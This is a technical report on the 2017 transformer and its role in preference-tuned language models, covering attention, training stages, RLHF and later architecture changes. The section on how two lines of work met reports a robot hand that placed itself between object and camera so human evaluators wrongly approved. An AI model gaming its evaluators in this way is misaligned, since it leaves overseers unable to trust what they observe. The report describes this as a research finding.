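# The 2017 transformer as the base of preference-tuned language models

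## Language models, pretraining and preference tuning

The transformer is a neural network design that eight researchers at Google published in June 2017, at first as a better way to translate text. Most large language models, including the ones behind ChatGPT, descend from it. Such a model is first trained to predict what comes next in a document. Preference tuning is a later round of training that helps turn this predictor into an assistant. People compare answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the training raises the probability of answers like the ones they chose. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

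### Tokens, logits and probabilities

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. Common words usually have their own token, and rarer ones are split into several. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, used vocabularies of about 37,000 tokens for English-German translation and 32,000 for English-French. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

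At each step the network produces one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose someone asks a language model whether a shop is open. The model has written "It is", and the only plausible next tokens are "open", "closed" and "empty". If their logits are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the logit of "closed" rises from 1 to 2, the probabilities become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. "Open" and "empty" lose probability even though their logits are unchanged, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

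The model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. So the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If "It" has a probability of 0.6 as the first token, "is" has 0.9 after "It", and "open" has 0.67 after "It is", then the answer "It is open" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.67, or about 0.36. "It is closed" has a probability of 0.13. A real answer also finishes with an end marker, whose probability is one more factor. These products shrink quickly as answers get longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Researchers therefore mostly work with the logarithms of probabilities, which are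 added instead of multiplied. The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", a word from reinforcement learning, and here means the language model being tuned, treated as a probability distribution over whole answers.

The logits depend on the text so far and on the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model that Ziegler and colleagues tuned had 774 million parameters, and the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model did. In text prediction, the loss for one token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the shop sentence continued with "closed", the loss is −log 0.24, or about 1.4.

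The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction, then moves on to the next batch of text. For this loss, the slope with respect to a token's logit is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token was correct. In the example, the slopes are 0.67 for "open", −0.76 for "closed" and 0.09 for "empty", so the step pushes "closed" up and the other two down, "open" much harder than "empty". But the step changes the parameters, and the model uses the same parameters for every text, so a correction to one sentence also shifts the predictions for others, sometimes usefully and sometimes not.

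One more quantity measures how far such shifts have gone. The KL divergence of a new distribution $\pi$ from an old one $\rho$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and grows as they separate. In the shop example, the change from (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) to (0.47, 0.47, 0.06) has a KL divergence of about 0.12. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.11. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

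### The usual stages of training

An assistant usually goes through pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning. InstructGPT, which was built from GPT-3, is a convenient example because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for each stage. The figures are now old, and their proportions can't be assumed to hold for current models.

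In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, without any human judgments. The resulting base model continues documents, which is not quite the same as answering people. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, it wrote more story prompts in French. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options. These continuations would make sense in a page of writing exercises or an exam paper. InstructGPT told the frog story and explained the list, though its explanation wasn't fully correct. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate the difference between the models, but did not choose among the outputs. GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, so the base model already had some of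 the ability but used it unreliably.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token. After this stage, the model answers a request instead of just continuing its text.

More and better demonstrations may not be enough, because a model that predicts human text well does not necessarily write well. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave several reasons for this. The prediction loss cannot treat an invented fact as worse than an unusual synonym. It also trains the model to give probability to every demonstration, including the poor ones. And when the model generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens, which may look unlike anything in the demonstrations. Ouyang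 and colleagues found that their model's loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the data, but further passes still improved people's ratings of its answers, and they trained for 16.

Preference tuning uses judgments about answers that models have written. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives a whole answer one score. They then had the model being tuned answer about 31,000 further prompts, which needed no human labels, and adjusted it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to raise its scores. Newer methods such as DPO train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Preference tuning changes the balance among answers that the model could in principle already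 give, making the kinds that labelers ranked high more common.

During this last stage, the training objective penalizes the policy for its KL divergence from the reference model, a frozen copy of the network from before reinforcement learning began. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

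Tuning took far less computation than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second sustained for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, together under 2% of the computation used for pretraining. Developers have since added other kinds of training after pretraining, notably reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, so no learned reward is needed.

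### How two lines of work met

Vaswani and his co-authors submitted the transformer paper on 12 June 2017. The next day OpenAI announced an unrelated project with DeepMind on learning from human judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes that project in full. Christiano and colleagues were training game-playing programs and simulated robots, and many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. They therefore showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

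The method used comparisons because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to give consistent scores. OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), described an early weakness. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, and evaluators approved because it appeared to be grasping the object. Adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth fixed that case.

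Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a transformer language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2. With only 5,000 human choices, each of the best of four continuations, they tuned the model to write more cheerful or more vividly descriptive text. Labelers preferred the results to the untuned model's about 86% of the time. Tuning worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, skipping irrelevant openings. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to a crude baseline consisting of the article's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

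Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries with larger models and much closer supervision of the labelers. They trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their rate of agreement with the researchers, which was 77%. The dataset grew to 64,832 comparisons. On Reddit posts, the tuned model of 1.3 billion parameters beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised fine-tuning. Some of the advantage came from the tuned models' longer summaries, but controlling for length lowered their preference rates by only about 5 percentage points.

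Ouyang and colleagues then extended preference tuning beyond a single task. Their prompts came mainly from customers of OpenAI's API and covered brainstorming, rewriting, question answering and other requests. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-size GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT added information not in that text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

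InstructGPT's 85% preference rate over GPT-3 fell to 71% when the researchers added a few well-chosen examples to GPT-3's prompt, so part of the gain was available without changing any parameters. Scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation dropped during reinforcement learning, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in ordinary pretraining updates. Because InstructGPT followed instructions more closely, it was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful and much more toxic when told to be toxic.

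### Architecture or training

InstructGPT and GPT-3 have the same architecture, so the differences between them must come from the additional training. Comparing them gives good evidence of what training can do, but none of what the transformer contributes, because every language model in this history, starting with Ziegler and colleagues' models, was a transformer. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that a tuned model's behaviour depends on the underlying model and its training data, the fine-tuning data and the alignment method. Their list includes the architecture only implicitly, as part of the underlying model.

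The data seem enough to explain some behaviours. InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had instructed labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims. The copied summaries are harder to explain from the data alone. Ziegler and colleagues told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't tell them to penalise copying, which explains why copying was rewarded. It doesn't explain why the network could reproduce long stretches of its input so easily, since they had built no special copying mechanism into it. Attention, the part of the transformer that gives the model direct access to any earlier token, may be part of the reason.

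The rest of this report is about which effects and limits of preference tuning come from the transformer's architecture, and which come from the data and the training objective. Better comparisons or a different objective might remove a fault that comes from training, but fixing one that comes from the architecture would require a different network or a workaround.

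## The 2017 transformer, step by step

The 2017 transformer was a translation model, and its designers mainly wanted to make training faster. Current language models still use most of its parts.

### The problem with recurrence

In 2017 the leading translation systems were mostly recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes a sentence one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it in a vector (a list of numbers). Each summary depends on the previous one, so the network can't begin work on token 10 until it has finished the first nine. Graphics processors are fast because they do many multiplications at once, and working in sequence leaves much of that capacity idle. Training on many sentences in parallel helps, but memory limits how many fit, especially when they are long.

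Long distances between related words also cause trouble. If the second word of a sentence determines the form of the fortieth, the information has to survive 38 updates of the summary, and the gradient the network needs to learn this connection has to travel back through the same 38 updates.

Researchers had already found partial remedies. Some had added attention to recurrent networks, which gave each output position a direct link to every input position, but the networks still processed positions one after another. Others had built convolutional networks, which process all positions in parallel but connect only neighbouring positions in each layer, so distant words interact only after several layers. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani and colleagues removed both recurrence and convolution and relied on attention to carry information between positions. They compared the options for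 a sequence of $n$ tokens, with a vector of $d$ numbers at each position. In the table, self-attention means attention among the positions of a single sequence.

| Layer type | Operations per layer | Steps that must run one after another | Longest path between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | $n^2 \cdot d$ | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | $n \cdot d^2$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Convolutional, kernel width $k$ | $k \cdot n \cdot d^2$ | constant | $\log_k n$ at best |
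| Self-attention over $r$ neighbours | $r \cdot n \cdot d$ | constant | $n/r$ |

These growth rates leave out constant factors. For a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, $n^2 d$ is about 1.3 million and $n d^2$ is about 13 million, so self-attention seems to need about a tenth as much computation. The two are equal at 512 tokens, and at 5,000 tokens self-attention needs about ten times as much.

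The first column understates how much computation attention requires, because it leaves out the matrix multiplications that prepare the vectors for comparison. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight designers, included them in *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) and got a total of order $n d^2$ whenever $n$ is no larger than $d$, the same order as recurrence. At sentence length, therefore, attention's advantage was mostly in the other two columns, since it can process all positions at once and any two positions are one step apart.

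### From token to vector

Suppose the network has to translate "The shop is closed" into German as "Der Laden ist geschlossen" and, for simplicity, that every word is one token. The network first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of 512 numbers that it looks up in a table. Training sets the numbers in this table along with the other parameters.

Attention by itself takes no account of order. It computes weighted sums, and a sum is the same whichever way round its terms come, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would give each word exactly the same vector. To prevent this, the network adds a second vector to each embedding, one that depends only on the position:

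$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right)$$

Here $pos$ is the position and $i$ numbers the 256 pairs of dimensions. The first pair is the sine and cosine of the position, so position 1 gets (0.84, 0.54) and position 2 gets (0.91, −0.42). This pair repeats about every six positions. Each later pair varies more slowly, and the slowest takes about 60,000 positions to repeat. The fast pairs separate neighbouring positions and the slow ones separate distant positions, a little like the hands of a clock.

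Moving $k$ positions along rotates each pair of sinusoid values by a fixed angle, whatever the starting point. A rotation is a linear operation, which a network can learn easily, so Vaswani and colleagues guessed that the sinusoids would help the model learn relations such as "three tokens back". They also tried learning a separate vector for every position, which worked almost equally well, but kept the sinusoids because these might extend to sequences longer than any in training. Many later models instead use rotary positions, which apply a similar rotation inside the attention calculation.

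### One attention head

In German, a closed shop is "geschlossen", but a closed road is usually "gesperrt". The vector at "closed" therefore needs information from the vector at "shop", which attention supplies.

An attention head multiplies the vector $x$ at each position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: the query $q = xW^Q$, the key $k = xW^K$ and the value $v = xW^V$. The head compares the query at "closed" with the key at every position. The better a key matches, the more of that position's value the head adds to the result, so the query and keys determine which positions the information comes from. Training adjusts the matrices to lower the prediction loss, without specifying what a query should mean.

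The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The head divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the keys, and applies softmax, the function that also turns logits into probabilities. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole calculation is

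$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ has one row for each query and one column for each key, and softmax works on each row separately.

As an example, take a sequence of three positions and keys of length 4. The query is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Since $\sqrt{4}$ is 2, the scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns them into weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the values at the three positions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is

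$$0.665 \cdot (1, 0) + 0.245 \cdot (0, 1) + 0.090 \cdot (1, 1) = (0.755,\ 0.335)$$

The output is a weighted average of the values. The weights sum to 1, so a position can gain weight only if others lose it, which matters in very long inputs.

Without the division by 2, the weights would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, much more concentrated on one position. The effect grows with the length of the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so its typical size is $\sqrt{d_k}$. This is 2 for keys of length 4 and 8 for the transformer's keys of length 64. At length 64, dot products of 16, 8 and 0 would be as typical as 4, 2 and 0 are in the example, and without scaling they would give the first position a weight of 0.9997.

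Such lopsided weights hinder learning. The slope of the top weight with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the weight. The slope is 0.22 at a weight of 0.665 and 0.0003 at 0.9997, so training could hardly adjust a head that began with such a high top weight. *Attention Is All You Need* gives this only as a suspected reason for an earlier finding that unscaled dot products did worse than a different comparison function, a small neural network, when the keys were long. Dot products were faster in practice because they can use highly optimised routines for multiplying matrices.

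### Several heads in each layer

A single head produces one weighted average per position. For "closed", the network might need the subject from one place and the tense from another, and averaging would blur the two together. The transformer therefore runs eight heads in parallel in each attention layer. Each head has its own three matrices, which reduce the 512 numbers at a position to a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. The layer joins the eight 64-number outputs into one vector of 512 and multiplies it by another learned matrix, the output projection $W^O$. Because each head is an eighth of the full width, the eight together take about as much computation as one full-width head.

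Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of heads while holding the amount of computation fixed. A single full-width head scored 0.9 points lower on their measure of translation quality than eight or sixteen heads, and 32 very narrow heads scored 0.4 points lower. Having several heads helped, but the network still worked passably with one. The researchers also inspected trained models and found heads that did visibly different jobs, many of them related to the grammar of the sentence, though nobody had assigned these jobs.

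### The rest of the layer

Attention is the first of two sub-layers in each layer of the encoder, the half of the network that processes the English sentence. The other is a feed-forward layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\ xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The first matrix expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048. The maximum replaces every negative result with zero, and the second matrix brings the vector back to 512. Without the zeroing step, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the expansion would gain nothing. With it, each of the 2,048 inner units detects some pattern in the input and adds to the output only when that pattern is present. Each layer has its own two matrices and applies them at every position. No information moves between positions here, so information from "shop" can reach "closed" only through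 attention.

Neither sub-layer replaces the vector it receives. The network adds the sub-layer's output to its input and then normalises the sum:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x))$$

The addition is called a residual connection. With it, a sub-layer only has to compute a change to the vector. The gradient also has a short route back past each sub-layer as well as through it, which makes deep networks easier to train. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the numbers in the vector and divides by their standard deviation, so (3, 1, 1, 3) becomes (1, −1, −1, 1). It then applies a learned scale and shift to each dimension. This keeps the vectors at a similar size as they pass through the stack.

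### Encoder, decoder and causal mask

The encoder is a stack of six such layers. Each position can take information from all the positions before and after it, because the whole English sentence is available from the start. The encoder outputs one vector of 512 numbers for each English token, which now contains information about the token's context.

The decoder, which writes the German, also has six layers, each with three sub-layers: self-attention, cross-attention and a feed-forward layer, in that order. In cross-attention, the queries come from the German positions, and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. When the decoder is about to write "geschlossen", a query from the German side can match the key at "closed" and retrieve its value, which already contains information from "shop". Most current language models have only a decoder, without cross-attention, and process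 the request and the answer as one continuous text.

After the last layer, the decoder multiplies the vector at the current position by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary, which gives one logit per token. The 2017 model reused its embedding table for this matrix, so the logit of "geschlossen" is the dot product of the final vector and the embedding of "geschlossen". The last layers therefore have to turn the vector towards the embeddings of plausible next tokens. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

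The decoder's self-attention works like the encoder's, except that each position can take information only from itself and earlier positions. A causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. Because $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, later positions get zero weight, and the remaining weights sum to 1. In the example above, masking the third position changes the weights from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.731, 0.269 and 0, and the output becomes (0.731, 0.269).

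The mask is there for training, when the German translation is already known and the network processes all of it at once. The decoder receives a start marker followed by "Der Laden ist" and has to predict "Der", "Laden", "ist" and "geschlossen" at the four positions. Without the mask, the position that has to predict "Laden" could copy it from the position to its right. With the mask in every layer, each prediction depends only on the tokens before it. One pass therefore yields a prediction, a loss and a gradient for every position, and the predictions are the same as in a token-by-token calculation.

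### Scoring in parallel, writing in series

Generation doesn't get this benefit, because the model has to choose "Laden" before the embedding of "Laden" can enter the decoder and influence the next prediction. A four-token translation therefore takes five passes, including one for the end marker.

The mask still saves some work during generation. Later tokens can't affect the vectors at earlier positions, so the keys and values at those positions never change, and the model can store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. But to produce each token, the processor has to fetch the whole cache and the parameters from memory. According to Shazeer, processors can do arithmetic up to a hundred times faster than they can move data, so they spend much of their time waiting for data.

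He measured the difference on a six-layer translation model with 211 million parameters, running 1,024 sentences at once on one of Google's AI processors. The encoder took 1.7 microseconds per token and the decoder took 46, about 27 times as long. Decoder layers do somewhat more work than encoder layers because they include cross-attention, but not nearly enough to explain that gap. Training on a pair of tokens, one in each language, took 13.2 microseconds, including computing the gradient and updating the parameters, so generating a token took more than three times as long as training on a pair.

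Speculative decoding speeds up generation by using this asymmetry. A small, fast draft model writes several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. According to *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026), the large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects and usually replaces that one with a token of its own. A large model working alone needs nine passes in a row to write nine tokens. In the example in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026), the draft model proposes five of them at a time, so the large model needs fewer passes, and the probabilities of its outputs don't change. The draft model still has to write its tokens one after another, but it does so faster than the large model would.

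The same asymmetry affects the efficiency of preference tuning. Computing the probability a model assigns to an existing answer takes one pass, however long the answer is. Methods such as DPO, which train on stored comparisons, need only these probabilities. RLHF in the style of InstructGPT also needs the model to generate new answers during training, one token at a time.

### The translation experiments

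The transformer came in two sizes. The base model had six encoder and six decoder layers, a width of 512, eight attention heads of width 64 and an inner width of 2,048 in the feed-forward layers. Each attention sub-layer has four matrices that each amount to 512 by 512, or about 1 million parameters in all, and each feed-forward layer has about 2 million. The whole network has about 19 million parameters for attention, 25 million for the feed-forward layers and 19 million for the embedding table. These add up to 63 million, close to the 65 million that *Attention Is All You Need* reports. The big model had twice the width, inner width and number of heads, and 213 million parameters.

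The researchers trained the models on public collections of translated sentences, about 4.5 million pairs for English-German and 36 million for English-French. Each training step used about 25,000 tokens in each language. Training on eight Nvidia P100 graphics processors took 12 hours for the base model and 3.5 days for the big model. To produce a translation, the researchers used beam search, keeping the four most promising partial translations at every step instead of committing to one.

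"Attention Is All You Need" measured translation quality with BLEU, which compares a machine's translation with one written by a human. BLEU calculates the share of the machine's words that also occur in the human version, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and applies a penalty if the translation is too short. If the human wrote "the shop is closed now" and the machine wrote "the shop is closed today", the shares are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. Their product is 0.2, and its fourth root is 0.67, which BLEU reports as 67. "The store has shut today" would score zero, although it means the same as the machine's translation. Researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, where such differences in wording partly even out.

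The big model scored 28.4 on English-German, compared with 26.4 for the best earlier result, which came from an ensemble of convolutional networks. The base model scored 27.3 with less than a twentieth of the ensemble's training computation. The reported English-French score differs between versions of the paper. The conference proceedings give 41.0, which beats every earlier single model but falls slightly short of the best ensemble, at 41.3. A later revision of *Attention Is All You Need* gives 41.8 in its abstract and results table, which would beat the ensemble, but a sentence in the body still gives 41.0. The abstract on the conference's web page also gives a different English-German score, 27.5.

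BLEU scores from different papers may also not be comparable. The score depends on how researchers split the human translation into words and on whether capital letters count. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one translation system's output in several common ways and got results that differed by up to 1.8 points. He listed the transformer paper among those whose scoring method he couldn't determine. For English to German, however, the spread in his test was only 0.8 points, or 0.9 when he ignored capitals, which is less than the transformer's 2-point lead. Shazeer later trained a transformer of almost the same size as the big model, scored it with the standard tool that Post had released, and also got 28.4 with beam search. The English-German lead is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

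One of the smaller experiments suggests that predicting text well is different from writing it well. It tested label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct token a probability of about 0.9 and spread the rest over the vocabulary. Label smoothing made prediction worse, raising perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) from 4.67 to 4.92. But it also raised the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 25.3 to 25.8 on the development set. The gain is small, and the paper gives only one score for each variant. Still, it fits the later experience with InstructGPT, whose answers kept improving after its prediction loss had stopped improving.

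The speed of training probably mattered more in the long run than the BLEU scores. Training the big model took about $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. Pretraining GPT-3, three years later, took roughly 14,000 times as many. Training at that scale would have been much harder with a network that had to process each text one token at a time.

### The residual stream

Researchers who study the inside of language models usually describe the vector at each position as a running total, carried up through the network by the residual connections. Each layer takes its input from this total and adds its output back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called the total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through it.

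The description of the residual stream as a plain sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs fits later models better than the original. The 2017 design normalises after each addition, so it rescales the total at every sub-layer. Elhage and colleagues described models that normalise only the copy each layer takes as input, so the stream remains a plain sum.

Treating the vector as a sum makes the network easier to analyse. Multiplying the joined outputs of the heads by $W^O$ is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own slice of $W^O$ and adding the results. Each head in a layer therefore works independently and adds its own contribution to the stream. The logits are also sums of contributions, ignoring the last normalisation, because they come from multiplying the final state of the stream by another matrix. A token's logit can rise because a single head added to it or because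 many layers each added a little.

The embedding also contributes directly to the logits, bypassing every layer. This direct path can only reflect which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Anything that depends on the wider context has to come through attention. Elhage and colleagues found that even a network with a single attention layer learns patterns in which an earlier token, anywhere in the text, raises the probability of a particular next token. An attention head gives weight to the earlier token and adds information about it to the stream at the current position, which then reaches the logits. Copying a word from the input needs little more than this, so a transformer requires no special mechanism for it. That fits the summaries in which the tuned GPT-2 model repeated whole sentences, though it doesn't prove that the model copied them this way.

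The stream has a limited number of dimensions, and whatever a layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it out. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many inner units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a network of 50 layers, the units below outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. Many pieces of information must therefore share the same dimensions, and we can't expect a single number in the vector to have a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some units and heads mainly delete what earlier layers have added.

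The researchers worked out these results on very small networks, with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. They had made much less progress on feed-forward layers, which hold about two-fifths of the parameters in the 2017 base model.

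## What has changed in the architecture since 2017

Most public language models of 2026 are still recognisably the decoder half of the 2017 translation model. Designers have replaced its parts one at a time, mainly to keep deep networks stable during training or to process long texts with fewer computing resources. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka (2025) noted that recent models were still very similar in structure to GPT-2, from 2019.

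| 2017 design | Common design now | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | Decoder only | One stack can train on any text |
| Normalisation after each sub-layer | Normalisation before each sub-layer | More stable training of deep stacks |
| Layer normalisation | RMSNorm | Less computation, fewer parameters |
| Position vector added to the embedding | Rotation of queries and keys | Scores depend on the distance between tokens |
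| Plain feed-forward layer | Gated feed-forward layer | Better results for the same size, according to its supporters |
| One feed-forward network per layer | Mixture of experts | More parameters without more computation per token |
| Separate keys and values for every head | Shared or compressed keys and values | Smaller KV cache |
| Full attention in every layer | Often full attention in only some layers | Cheaper long texts |

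### Changes inside a layer

A translation system handles two texts, so it makes sense to have one stack for each. A general language model has only one text, and a decoder alone can learn from every token of it. The causal mask then applies to the request as well as the answer, so a question at the end of a long document doesn't affect the vectors the model computes for the document.

Most later models normalise only each sub-layer's input and leave the running total unnormalised. Raschka cites a 2020 study by Xiong and colleagues, who found that this gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training and makes a careful warm-up of the step size less necessary. Designers still disagree about where to normalise. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises each sub-layer's output just before adding it to the running total, and Google's Gemma 3 normalises both the input and the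 output.

RMSNorm simplifies the 2017 transformer's normalisation. It divides a vector by the square root of its mean squared entry, without first subtracting the average. It turns (3, 1, 1, 3) into (1.34, 0.45, 0.45, 1.34), while the 2017 method gives (1, −1, −1, 1).

Rotary positions leave the embedding free of position information. Each head instead rotates its queries and keys, pair of dimensions by pair of dimensions, through an angle proportional to the position. If $R_a$ is a rotation by the angle $a$, a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ have the dot product

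$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{n\theta}\,k) = q \cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

The attention score depends on the positions $m$ and $n$ only through their difference, $n-m$, so the same query and key, three tokens apart, get the same score at the start of a text and 10,000 tokens in. The sinusoidal position encodings of 2017 made such a relation easy to learn but did not guarantee it.

The usual feed-forward layer now has a gate. In the version called SwiGLU, one set of inner units scales another, entry by entry:

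$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW_1) \odot xW_3\big)\,W_2, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Swish is a smooth alternative to ReLU, the function in the 2017 transformer that sets negative numbers to zero. The gate needs a third matrix, so designers usually make the inner layer narrower to keep the parameter count about the same.

A mixture of experts changes the feed-forward layer more drastically, replacing the single network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and 256 experts in each such layer. Each token passes through eight experts that the router picks and one that is always active, so it uses only 37 billion parameters. This saves computation but not storage, since the router may pick any of the other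 experts for the next token.

The Chinese company MiniMax tested whether to use a few large experts or many small ones. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares 32 experts with 128 in models of 17.8 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. The 128-expert model scored higher on a mathematics benchmark (24.1 versus 19.6) but only slightly higher on a broad test of knowledge (40.2 versus 39.8).

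### The size of the KV cache

The KV cache grows with every token the model reads or writes. MiniMax-M2 has 62 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values, and handles texts of up to 192,000 tokens. Suppose each key and each value has 128 numbers of two bytes each, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes as a common configuration. One token then needs

$$2 \times 62 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 253{,}952 \text{ bytes},$$

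or about a quarter of a megabyte. A full text needs 49 gigabytes, and that is for one conversation. The total is a product of the number of tokens, layers, sets per layer, numbers per set and bytes per number, and designers have found ways to shrink every one of these factors.

Grouped-query attention reduces the number of sets of keys and values by having several query heads share each set. Shazeer's 2019 paper on fast decoding had already proposed the extreme case, a single set for all heads. MiniMax-M2 has 48 query heads per layer, and six heads share each set. With a separate set for every head, as in 2017, the cache would take 293 gigabytes. The model can still read every past token, but the six heads must compare their different queries with the same keys. Raschka mentions tests in which grouped queries did about as well as separate keys, and DeepSeek's own tests, in which they did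 worse.

DeepSeek uses latent compression, which stores one short vector per token instead of separate keys and values for every head. The model computes all heads' keys and values from that vector when needed. This adds a matrix multiplication but shrinks the cache, and in DeepSeek's tests it did slightly better than separate keys and values for every head. The cache still grows by one entry per token.

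Layers can also share keys and values. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 4 family has 35 layers, but only the first 15 compute their own keys and values, and the other 20 reuse them. In *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, Raschka puts the memory saving at 2.7 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens.

These methods store less about each token but still let a layer read every token. The other methods restrict which tokens a layer can read, or stop storing tokens individually.

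Sparse attention usually keeps the whole cache and reads only part of it. In DeepSeek's version, a scoring step that takes little compute picks the past entries that seem most relevant to the current query, and the attention calculation uses only those. If the scoring step misses a token that matters, the head can't use it for that query, though a later query may still select it.

A sliding window is a cruder way to shrink the cache. In Gemma 3, five out of every six layers can read only the most recent 1,024 tokens. With a context of 128,000 tokens, this cuts the cache to about 17% of its full size, but the model depends on the remaining layer in each six to retrieve older tokens.

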